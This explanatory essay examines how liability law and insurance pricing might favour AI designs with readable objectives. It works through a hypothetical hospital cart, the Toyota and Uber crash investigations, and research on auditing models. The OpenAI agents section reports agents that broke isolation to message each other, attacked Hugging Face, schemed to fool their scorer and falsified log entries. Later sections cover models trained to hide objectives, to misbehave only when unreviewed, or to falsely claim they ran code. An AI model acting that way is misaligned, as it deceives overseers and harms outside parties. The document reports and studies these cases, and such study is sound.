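# Liability and insurance pricing as incentives for inspectable AI designs

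## How liability and insurance could affect the design of AI systems

Liability law governs who pays when one party's activity injures another. When the two have no contract, the main rules come from tort law, which lets the injured person sue for compensation in a civil court. Liability insurance shifts part of that cost to an insurer in return for a regular payment. Economists treat both as ways to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, and its insurer has a reason to charge more if the firm is careless.

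AI developers also face the prospect of paying when their systems hurt people or damage property. This may make them test more or delay a release, but it is less clear whether it would change how they build the system. A developer could choose an *inspectable design*, which is an AI system built so that people can read what it is trying to achieve and check this against what it did. Such a system may perform somewhat worse than the alternatives. The *performance penalty* is the capability, speed or revenue that a developer gives up by choosing an inspectable design. The prospect of paying for harm would have to outweigh this penalty.

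### An accident in a hospital corridor

In a hypothetical case, a robot cart that carries medicines between hospital wards tries to squeeze past a visitor stepping out of a lift, and a wheel breaks the visitor's ankle.

Suppose the cart runs on a planner, a program that lists the possible moves and picks the one with the lowest score on a written cost function. The function adds the seconds a move takes to a penalty for coming close to people, which is a closeness rating times a multiplier set by the developer. Waiting for the visitor takes six seconds and brings the cart close to nobody, so it scores 6. Squeezing past takes two seconds and has a closeness rating of 0.5. If the multiplier is 20, squeezing past scores 2 + 10 = 12 and the cart waits. If the multiplier is 4, it scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the cart squeezes past. An investigator who finds the 4 in the settings file can redo the sum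 and see why the cart moved. If the file's history shows that an engineer cut the number from 20 to 4 after complaints about late deliveries, the investigator also knows who chose speed over caution, and when. The cost function is an *explicit objective*, meaning a goal, cost function or reward specification held in a separate, readable part of the system.

The same cart could instead be an *end-to-end trained system*, which learns its behaviour, including any goals it has, as a whole and stores it in network weights. It turns camera images into wheel commands, and its balance between speed and caution lies somewhere in millions of numbers, no single one of which represents caution. Investigators can still read the logs or replay the scene with the visitor a metre further away. They may even find the reward formula used in training. That formula shows what the developer rewarded, but the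 network may have learned something else that earned the same reward, such as stopping for people in hospital uniform because everyone in the simulator wore one.

The models behind today's chatbots and software agents are much closer to the second cart. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers first train them on text from much of the internet, then extend their abilities through reinforcement learning and further training on specialised data. Some systems combine the two designs. A planner often relies on a trained network to spot people, and if that network missed the visitor, the cost function can be correct and still not explain the failure. How much an explicit objective adds to a *post-incident audit* therefore depends on where the failure occurred. Such an audit investigates a harm to establish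 what the system did, what it was pursuing and what its developer knew.

### The legal rules

Under *negligence*, also called fault-based liability, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards this as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), judges and juries can use precedent and expert opinion to decide what care was reasonable, and courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The hospital visitor would have to show that the developer was careless, for instance by lowering the multiplier without testing the result, and that this carelessness, not some other feature of the cart, caused the broken ankle.

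Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The classic cases are abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list. If strict liability applied to the cart, the visitor could recover damages without knowing about the multiplier.

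In a *product liability* case, the court asks whether a defective product caused the harm, whereas an ordinary tort case turns on whether the defendant acted carelessly, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The defect may be in the manufacture of a single unit, in the warnings and instructions, or in the design. A *design defect* is a flaw in the design of a whole product line, and courts usually judge it by weighing the product's risks against its benefits. The claimant may point to a *reasonable alternative design*, a safer and feasible design that the maker should have used. If planner carts were on the market and injured fewer people, the visitor's lawyers could cite one as the alternative, but they would have to argue that it was safer, not just easier to read. Van der Merwe and colleagues call product liability a mix of strict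 standards and others close to negligence, with a balance that varies from state to state, though it is often described as strict.

U.S. courts have not settled whether software is a product. Many used to limit product liability to tangible goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot and an underage user, a federal district court treated the chatbot as a product for claims based on defects such as missing age verification, but dismissed the parts based on what the chatbot expressed. European law has gone further. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software, including AI systems.

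Claimants must prove their case under both negligence and product liability, and an opaque system can make that expensive. The *malfunction doctrine* eases this burden by letting a court infer a defect or fault when a product plainly malfunctioned. In product cases, according to EBSCO's account, the claimant must first rule out causes other than a defect. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence cases for AI models that behave in clearly flawed ways.

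### What an insurer takes on

Liability insurers make about 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims, according to an estimate Trout cites in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). An AI developer may therefore pay for the harm its systems cause mainly through insurance premiums.

The *premium* is the price of the cover. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* published by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, distinguishes it from the *pure premium*, the portion equal to expected losses before the insurer adds expenses, taxes and profit. Say the cart's maker runs a 1 per cent risk each year of a $10 million judgment, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. Its policy has a *deductible* of $1 million, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and a *policy limit* of $5 million, the most the insurer will pay. If the judgment comes, the maker pays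 the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the maker pays the remaining $4 million. The pure premium is 1 per cent of $5 million, or $50,000.

An *exclusion* removes a class of losses from a policy's coverage. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. For an excluded loss, the developer is in the same position as if it had no insurance.

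Insurance gives a party less reason to take care, because someone else bears the loss. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, points out that it tends to grow with the amount of cover. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder through a deductible, by monitoring, and by making cover conditional on certain safety practices. They can also use *risk-based pricing*, which bases each customer's premium on that customer's expected losses. If the cart's maker halved its risk of a judgment and the insurer could tell, the pure premium would fall from $50,000 to $25,000.

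Some losses are too large for liability and insurance to provide enough incentive on their own. A firm is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of a trillion dollars of damage, the other a 1 per cent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer stands to lose all its assets either way. It also has little reason to buy insurance for damages it would never pay, which is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

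The effect of insurance also depends on who owns the insurer. A *captive* is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, so both the premium and the loss stay within one corporate group. A *mutual* belongs to its policyholders, so if several AI developers formed one, each would have money at stake in the others' accidents.

### From harm to design decision

For all this to reach the drawing board, a series of events has to connect:

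harm → investigation → legal finding → expected cost → premium → design decision

This chain can influence the choice between two designs only if it makes their liability costs differ. Suppose the cart's maker can build either the planner or the trained network, and the network delivers medicines faster. The planner's liability costs then have to be low enough to make up for its slower deliveries. If the two designs are treated the same at any link, the planner is still slower but saves the maker nothing on liability.

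Liability and insurance might not lead makers to choose the planner over the network. Logs and replays might explain the trained cart's accident well enough that the settings file adds little. A court might not need the explanation at all. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and accident rates without opening the "black box" of a network, just as they decide cases of human error without settling how the brain works. Even a finding that did depend on the design would not affect a firm that already faced more damages than it could pay. An insurer that set premiums by revenue would charge both makers alike. Even without these problems, a maker would still choose the network if the planner saved $10,000 a year in premiums but lost $200,000 in sales.

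The premium is the only link between liability and design that isn't always necessary. Developers pay directly for deductibles, losses above the policy limit and excluded losses, so a firm with little or no insurance bears most or all of the expected cost itself. Bad pricing by insurers weakens the incentive only for the share of losses they cover.

A link can also reverse the incentive. The multiplier of 4, with its dated entry in the file history, is strong evidence for the injured visitor. According to the abstract of Mark Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* on LexBlog, many tort scholars have concluded that the opacity of AI will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove negligence or a product defect. If they are right, and courts do not relax the burden of proof, readability would raise a developer's expected costs, because the maker of the trained cart would escape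 some judgments that the maker of the planner would lose.

### Safe, documented and readable

It helps to separate three properties when choosing between the two carts, although people who want AI developers to face the right incentives often discuss safety and transparency together.

A *safer* system causes less harm. Halving the trained cart's top speed and fitting a soft bumper would make it safer, but its goals would be no easier to read. A *better documented* system has more records, such as test results, incident logs and minutes of the meeting that approved its release. The trained cart could have all of these without its goals being any easier to read. A *readable* system has an objective that people can inspect and check against its behaviour. The planner cart with a multiplier of 4 is readable, although it broke someone's ankle.

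These properties can support one another. For example, someone who reads the 4 before the accident can change it back to 20. But a rule that rewards one property may do nothing for the others. An insurer that sets prices purely by past claims rewards safety, however the maker achieves it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, which calls for documentation. In a negligence case, a thorough testing record can help show reasonable care even if no one can read the system's objective. A rule rewards readability itself only if the developer does better because investigators can identify what the system was pursuing.

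Insurers could also reward practices that reduce liability without making AI systems safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe how cyber insurers bring in lawyers early after a breach to shield information from later lawsuits. This limits what the policyholder may have to pay but does not make its computers more secure.

### The disagreement among legal scholars

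Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects insurers to charge more for AI systems whose risks they cannot assess. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he calls this surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment", which developers could reduce by making their risks legible. The surcharge would favour inspectable designs only if insurers wanted a readable objective, and not just more test results on a trained network. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages firms from investigating their own systems, because a jury may see whatever they find. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell safe developers from unsafe ones, and expect them to fall back on crude measures such as firm size and industry sector, as they did in cyber insurance.

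## What investigators can establish after an AI incident

After the hospital accident, the visitor's lawyer and the cart maker's insurer would both want to know what goal the cart was pursuing when it squeezed past, what the maker knew about the risk, and whether another design would have prevented the ankle injury. The cart itself can't be sued, so the answers matter as evidence about the people involved. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use a system's observable features as evidence of human fault. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care.

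Investigators can look for this evidence in the system's logs and in its explicit objective, if it has one. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act, and developers can store this text with the logs. Investigators can also use *interpretability tools*, which analyze a trained network's weights or its *activations* (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input) to work out what the network represents.

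| | Explicit objective | Logs and written reasoning | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the system pursuing? | The goal its developer wrote down, though a learned component may pursue something else | What it did and the reasons it wrote, which may not be the real cause | Clues to goals and beliefs it never wrote down, some of them false |
| What did the developer know? | Who set or changed the goal, if the file has a history | Which warning signs were on record, though not who read them | Very little, unless the developer had already run the same tools |
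| Would another design have prevented the harm? | Investigators can change one value and redo the decision | Investigators can replay the recorded scene through another system | Investigators can alter activations and watch the behaviour change, with mixed success |

Real investigators have seldom had all three.

### Toyota's throttle: readable code, no log

Engineers wrote the throttle software in the 2005 Toyota Camry line by line, without machine learning, so an expert with enough time could read all of it. In September 2007, one of these cars sped out of control in Eufaula, Oklahoma, and hit a wall. The crash seriously injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

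Before the case came to trial, the US auto-safety agency and NASA reviewed Toyota's electronics for ten months and found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration, but a National Academy of Sciences panel said that nobody could rule out a software cause (Claims Journal, 2013). Lawyers suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, a software engineer. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) recalls leading a team of seven engineers from January 2012. They examined the source code in a secure room in Maryland for about 18 months.

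Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, explain how the team connected the code to the crash. The engineers began by looking for ways the computer's memory could become corrupted. Barr found that Toyota did not keep a second copy of every critical variable and that the main chip could not correct flipped bits, contrary to what NASA had believed. Toyota had also told NASA that the program used 41 per cent of the stack, an area of memory, but Barr put the worst case at 94 per cent. If the stack overflows, the program can overwrite other data.

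The team then found that a single flipped bit could stop one of the 24 tasks the software ran at once. The task that read the accelerator pedal also contained all five of the fail-safes that NASA had described, so they would stop working if it stopped. The engineers tested this by stopping the task in real cars. In one test, a car with a set speed of 68 mph went above 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

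All of this showed how a Camry could fail. It was harder to prove that Bookout's Camry had failed that way, because the software kept no record of such errors and restarting the car cleared them. Barr told the court that it was impossible to identify the specific defect with complete certainty, so he argued by elimination. The car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. A witness described an alert driver using the brakes, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. Barr concluded that the death of the task was more likely than not, the usual standard of proof in a civil case.

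The code was much better evidence on alternative designs. A second chip already received the brake and throttle signals and had spare memory. Barr proposed a rule that would restart the main computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing, at no cost per car. Toyota's cheaper 2005 Corolla already had one of the memory checks that the same year's Camry lacked, which is about as strong evidence of a reasonable alternative design as a claimant could hope for.

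As for what Toyota knew, the most damaging material came from comparing the code with the company's own statements, such as the 41 per cent figure and its public claim to follow an industry coding standard. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found "reckless disregard" of others, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013) reported. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), the parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Barr was the plaintiffs' expert, and Toyota's own expert defended the car's layers of protection. The case still shows that even fully readable software can leave investigators arguing from skid marks if the machine keeps no log. (Courts can respond to missing evidence by relaxing what the claimant must prove.)

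### The Tempe crash: a good log and a few readable rules

One night in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. Unlike the Camry, this car had recorded what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted those detections, so the board could reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

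The sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not work out that she was crossing into the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because false alarms had been making the cars brake erratically. That left only 0.2 seconds. A camera inside the car had recorded the safety driver looking down, and a phone was streaming a television show. The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

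The log showed that the perception software mistook a person for a vehicle, and the NTSB never had to explain why. What the car did next followed from rules that people at Uber had written and that investigators could read. The one-second delay is the closest parallel here to the cart's multiplier of 4, because Uber deliberately gave up some caution for smoother driving, and the board could trace that choice to the company. Investigators could also test whether the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving, would have avoided the collision. Volvo's simulations suggested that it would have in most variations of the scene. These simulations could be run without reading a network's weights, as long as there was a good enough record of where Herzberg and the car had been.

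### OpenAI's agents: motives in their own words

Unlike the software in Toyota's and Uber's cars, AI agents often write down reasons for their actions, and a 2026 incident gave outside investigators an unusually large collection of these. That July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The company intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

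OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

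To find out why the agents attacked, the investigators picked the 100 that had joined during the busiest hour. They had AI tools read each transcript and label every motive the agent expressed. Ninety-seven agents wanted to learn about or access the program that would score their work, 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The tools also picked a main motive for each agent. This was the scoring program for about 60 per cent of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. This fits other evidence that, before the attack began, many agents were already confident that their task had no valid solution and had spent days on other schemes to deceive the scorer.

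The percentages are less reliable than they look, because METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The AI tools that did the reading ran on the same model as about 5 per cent of the attackers. The tools made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, a tool failed to point out that an agent had deliberately given a malicious action an innocent description.

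At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, also contained entries that agents had falsified to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little sign of doctoring their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents had little reason to expect a scorer to look there. If so, a developer that rewarded its models for presentable reasoning would have weaker evidence after an accident.

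The incident also shows that a written objective may explain little of what agents do. The instructions required each agent to use one specified route into the target and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this and went to great lengths to get around it. They also believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI had never switched on that check. The agents' reasoning and messages explained why hundreds of them worked for days on disguising their cheating, and an investigator who had only the scoring code could not have learned this.

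METR could establish less about what OpenAI knew. Its agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Several researchers told the team that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also dates the start of the activity to May, citing a presentation by OpenAI staff. Warning signs therefore existed two months before the attack, but these accounts do not show whether anyone at OpenAI noticed them at the time or only found them afterwards, which could matter a great deal in a negligence case.

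METR offers little more than an educated guess about what an alternative design would have changed. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, because the test required hacking. The investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but had no mandate to test this.

### Searching the network itself

Even accurate logs can omit the real reason for an action. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. An investigator would therefore want to check a model's stated reasons against the network's internal activity.

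Researchers test how well auditors can find a model's hidden objective by planting one and asking them to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored it during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what to look for, and three succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. After a real accident, the injured person would not have the developer's training data.

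In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the experiment larger and repeatable. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished every run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

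When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and the continuations often revealed the hidden behaviour without any examination of the network's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than plain chat on the models most strongly trained against confession. On the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent. In court, a human expert who offered ten theories of a machine's motives, and included the right one about half the time, would be difficult to defend under cross-examination.

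These rates may understate what a well-funded team could do today, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer ones are much more capable. They may also overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow training can leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

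An investigator who already suspects a particular behaviour can do better. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrain a small, randomly chosen share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of that behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up faster than one without it. They tested this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by failing to mention obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten ways of prompting the models to misbehave did not reveal which model in a pair had the hidden behaviour. After retraining with 5 per cent of the parameters, that model showed the behaviour more strongly than its twin in all five pairs.

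The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained in. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false reports of having run code when it had no means of running it. Retraining 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters produced 64 per cent as much of this behaviour as retraining all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours the model was not known to have, verbally attacking users and recommending hard drugs.

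The auditor does not have to know what triggers the behaviour, but does need a rough idea of the behaviour to choose the examples. This is easier after an accident, which suggests what to look for. But the investigator needs permission to retrain the model and something to compare it with. Kane and colleagues have not yet tested their method against others in a realistic audit. A positive result would show only that the model has the tendency, and the injured person would still have to connect that tendency to the particular harm.

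In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a tool that tries to translate a model's activations into English. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. They gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model that Marks and colleagues had built. Agents with the tool found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents without it, and they could succeed without the training data.

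The tool has also helped diagnose a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Such a finding bears on the developer's conduct as well as the model's, because people at the company could have checked the training data.

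The descriptions contain invented details. They might correctly identify a passage as being about a historical dynasty, then name a king whom it never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a model acting as the reader could pick the true account of an activation over a false one. The model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the false account belonged to a different activation, but only 56 to 64 per cent of the time when the false account was a fluent version of the true one with one, two or four claims altered. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Training for longer does not reliably help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a reduction in false claims, but also finds that extended training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

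A lawsuit may depend on details such as whether the cart's network registered a person or only an obstacle. For now, these descriptions are most useful as leads that investigators can follow up in the training data or with further experiments, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Russian answers.

### What an explicit objective adds to good logs

Suppose both hospital carts kept complete logs. An investigator can use the times and the closeness rating of 0.5 in the planner's log to work out that the cart would have waited with any multiplier above 8. The maker had set it to 4, and the investigator can make this comparison without changing anything else about the cart.

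An investigator can use the trained cart's log to run a weaker version of the same test, replaying the scene through a more cautious network, as Volvo replayed the Tempe crash with its own braking system. The replay may show that the visitor would have been safe. But retraining a network to be more cautious can change much else about it, so the replay compares two products and does not isolate one decision. The maker can reply that the cautious version would have failed somewhere else.

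An explicit objective also takes less work to interpret. METR needed about $400,000 of computing and many fallible AI readers to estimate the goals of a group of agents, and it warned about the labels. An engineer can read the cart's cost function in an afternoon, and the opposing side's engineer will get the same result. If the file has a history, it also identifies who chose the objective. This holds only if the system cannot edit the file, which is worth checking after an incident in which agents falsified their own records.

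These advantages depend on the log recording the times and the closeness rating. Without them, the investigator knows the rule but cannot redo the calculation, and is in much the same position as Barr was with the Camry.

In other cases the objective doesn't help investigators, however good the log is. If the camera system failed to register the visitor, the planner scored an empty corridor, so the multiplier is irrelevant. The objective is also no help if the readable text does not control the behaviour, as with the instructions given to OpenAI's agents. If the log of the incident and a month of earlier logs show the cart travelling at twice the hospital's speed limit, a court can assess the maker's conduct without considering the cart's objective. Whichever cart the maker built, its cost function does not record whether anyone read the nurses' complaints about near misses, so investigators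 need emails, test reports and testimony to find out.

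## How fault-based and strict liability change the value of an inspectable design

The 4 in the cart's settings file costs its maker money only if a court has a use for it. To decide whether the maker was negligent, American lawyers often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

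B < P × L

Precautions rarely remove all the risk, so economists define P as the amount by which a precaution would reduce the probability of harm. Suppose the cart has a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a $10 million injury. Raising the multiplier from 4 to 20 would halve that risk, but slower deliveries would cost the maker $30,000 a year in sales. The change would reduce expected harm by 0.5 per cent of $10 million, or $50,000 a year. That is more than the lost sales, so a maker that leaves the multiplier at 4 is negligent.

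Under strict liability, the maker has to do this comparison instead of the court, looking for the lowest total of precaution costs and expected harm. Leaving the multiplier at 4 costs $100,000 a year in expected damages. Raising it costs $30,000 in lost sales and $50,000 in expected damages, or $80,000 in all. A rational maker would raise the multiplier under either rule if the court gets the numbers right and the maker can pay.

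Injured visitors bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm under negligence, because a careful maker owes nothing, while the maker bears it under strict liability. The choice of rule therefore affects how many carts the maker wants to sell. Economists distinguish the *care level*, which is how carefully someone does an activity, from the *activity level*, which is how much of it they do. Say another hospital would bring the maker $35,000 a year in profit, and carefully run carts there would still cause $50,000 of expected harm. The maker would take the contract under negligence but turn it down under strict liability, where it would lose $15,000. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent, but a driver who had to pay for every accident would weigh the view against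 the added risk.

### What readability is worth under each rule

An inspectable design is also a precaution, and its burden includes the performance penalty. It changes the maker's liability through a safety effect and an evidence effect. The safety effect is that engineers who can read the objective may find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. The evidence effect is that, after an accident, both sides can prove things they could not have proved about an opaque system.

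Let p be the chance of an accident and q the chance that the maker has to pay if one happens. The expected liability is then p × q × L. If the trained cart has the values p₀ and q₀, and the planner has p₁ and q₁, switching to the planner saves:

(p₀ − p₁) × q₀ × L + p₁ × (q₀ − q₁) × L

The part before the plus sign is the safety effect, and the rest is the evidence effect, which is negative if readability makes the maker more likely to lose in court. Under strict liability, q is close to 1 for both carts if the visitor can show that the cart hit her, so the evidence effect nearly disappears and the planner saves money only through fewer accidents.

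Some invented figures show how much results under the two rules can differ. Suppose the trained cart has a 1 per cent risk of causing a $10 million injury, and the planner has a 0.8 per cent risk because engineers catch some mistakes early. In a negligence case, the visitor has a 40 per cent chance of winning against the trained cart's maker. Against the planner's maker, she has a 10 per cent chance if the file history shows sensible decisions and an 80 per cent chance if it shows something like the cut from 20 to 4. The planner's risk stays at 0.8 per cent in both cases to isolate the effect of the evidence.

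| Expected liability per year | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cart | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Planner, file shows care | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Planner, file shows carelessness | $80,000 | $64,000 |

Under strict liability, the planner is worth $20,000 a year to its maker, whatever the file shows. Under negligence, it is worth $32,000 if the file shows care, and only $8,000 of that comes from greater safety. If the file shows carelessness, the planner costs its maker $24,000 more than the trained cart would.

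The maker has some control over what the file will show. With the planner, a good record instead of a bad one saves $56,000 under negligence. The trained cart's maker may gain much less from being careful, because the court has more trouble telling whether it was. A readable design therefore suits a firm that intends to take care and can afford to have people check. It is a poor choice for a firm that expects to cut corners. (The same arithmetic can discourage a firm from looking for problems at all.)

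Strict liability doesn't remove the evidence effect entirely. Ramakrishnan notes that proof of culpability can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Some strict rules also depend on what the system was doing. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails and steals identities. The bill would make the developer pay if the user could not have foreseen this and the same conduct by a human would be a tort.

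Many torts require a particular state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. The bill lets a court presume that an AI system had the state of mind the court would infer from similar human conduct, and lets the developer rebut that presumption. A developer would naturally cite the system's explicit objective as rebuttal evidence, but the victim would cite it too if it rewarded sales and put no weight on honesty.

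Written goals can also work against a careful developer. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, observes that developers typically write safety objectives as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer evidently intended. This meets the definition of a malfunction in the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, however well the developer designed the system. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". The cart's cost function might avoid this, because it weighs closeness against time, which shows that the maker accepted some risk of contact. In a negligence case, however, the visitor's lawyer would present the same trade-off to the jury as evidence against the maker.

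### When the harm is larger than the firm

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could leave its developer unable to pay the full damages, and this changes whether fault-based or strict liability gives the better incentive. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion in harm. The developer can adopt a basic safety regime that cuts the risk to 1 per cent for $10 million, an advanced one that cuts it to 0.5 per cent for $50 million, or a comprehensive one that cuts it to 0.1 per cent for $200 million.

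The table adds the cost of each regime to the developer's expected payments, in millions of dollars. Ramakrishnan does not give these totals, but they follow from his figures. They leave out the small effect of safety spending on the assets the developer has left to lose. The last two columns assume that the court always judges correctly whether the developer met the standard of care.

| Safety regime | Strict liability, firm can pay everything | Strict liability, firm can pay $5bn | Negligence, advanced regime required | Negligence, comprehensive regime required |
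|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

A developer that could pay for all the harm would choose the comprehensive regime, which is also the best choice for society. A strictly liable developer with only $5 billion to lose chooses the basic regime, because moving up to the advanced one would cost an extra $40 million but reduce its expected payments by only $25 million. That move would avert $1 billion of expected harm.

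A negligence rule works better if the court requires the advanced regime. The developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic regime. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's top lawyer could use this argument with its leadership, because following best practice would offer some protection from bankruptcy. The lawyer couldn't promise that protection under strict liability.

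The advantage disappears if the court requires the comprehensive regime. Compliance would cost $200 million, while even a developer that spent nothing on safety would expect to lose just $100 million, so the developer prefers to adopt the basic regime and risk losing everything. Yet under the Hand formula the court should require the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and averts another $800 million of expected harm. A court that applied the formula correctly would therefore end up with less safety than one that required only the advanced regime. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the costlier regimes, depending on how closely the court's standard tracks the reductions in risk, but on his own figures that is true only of the advanced regime.

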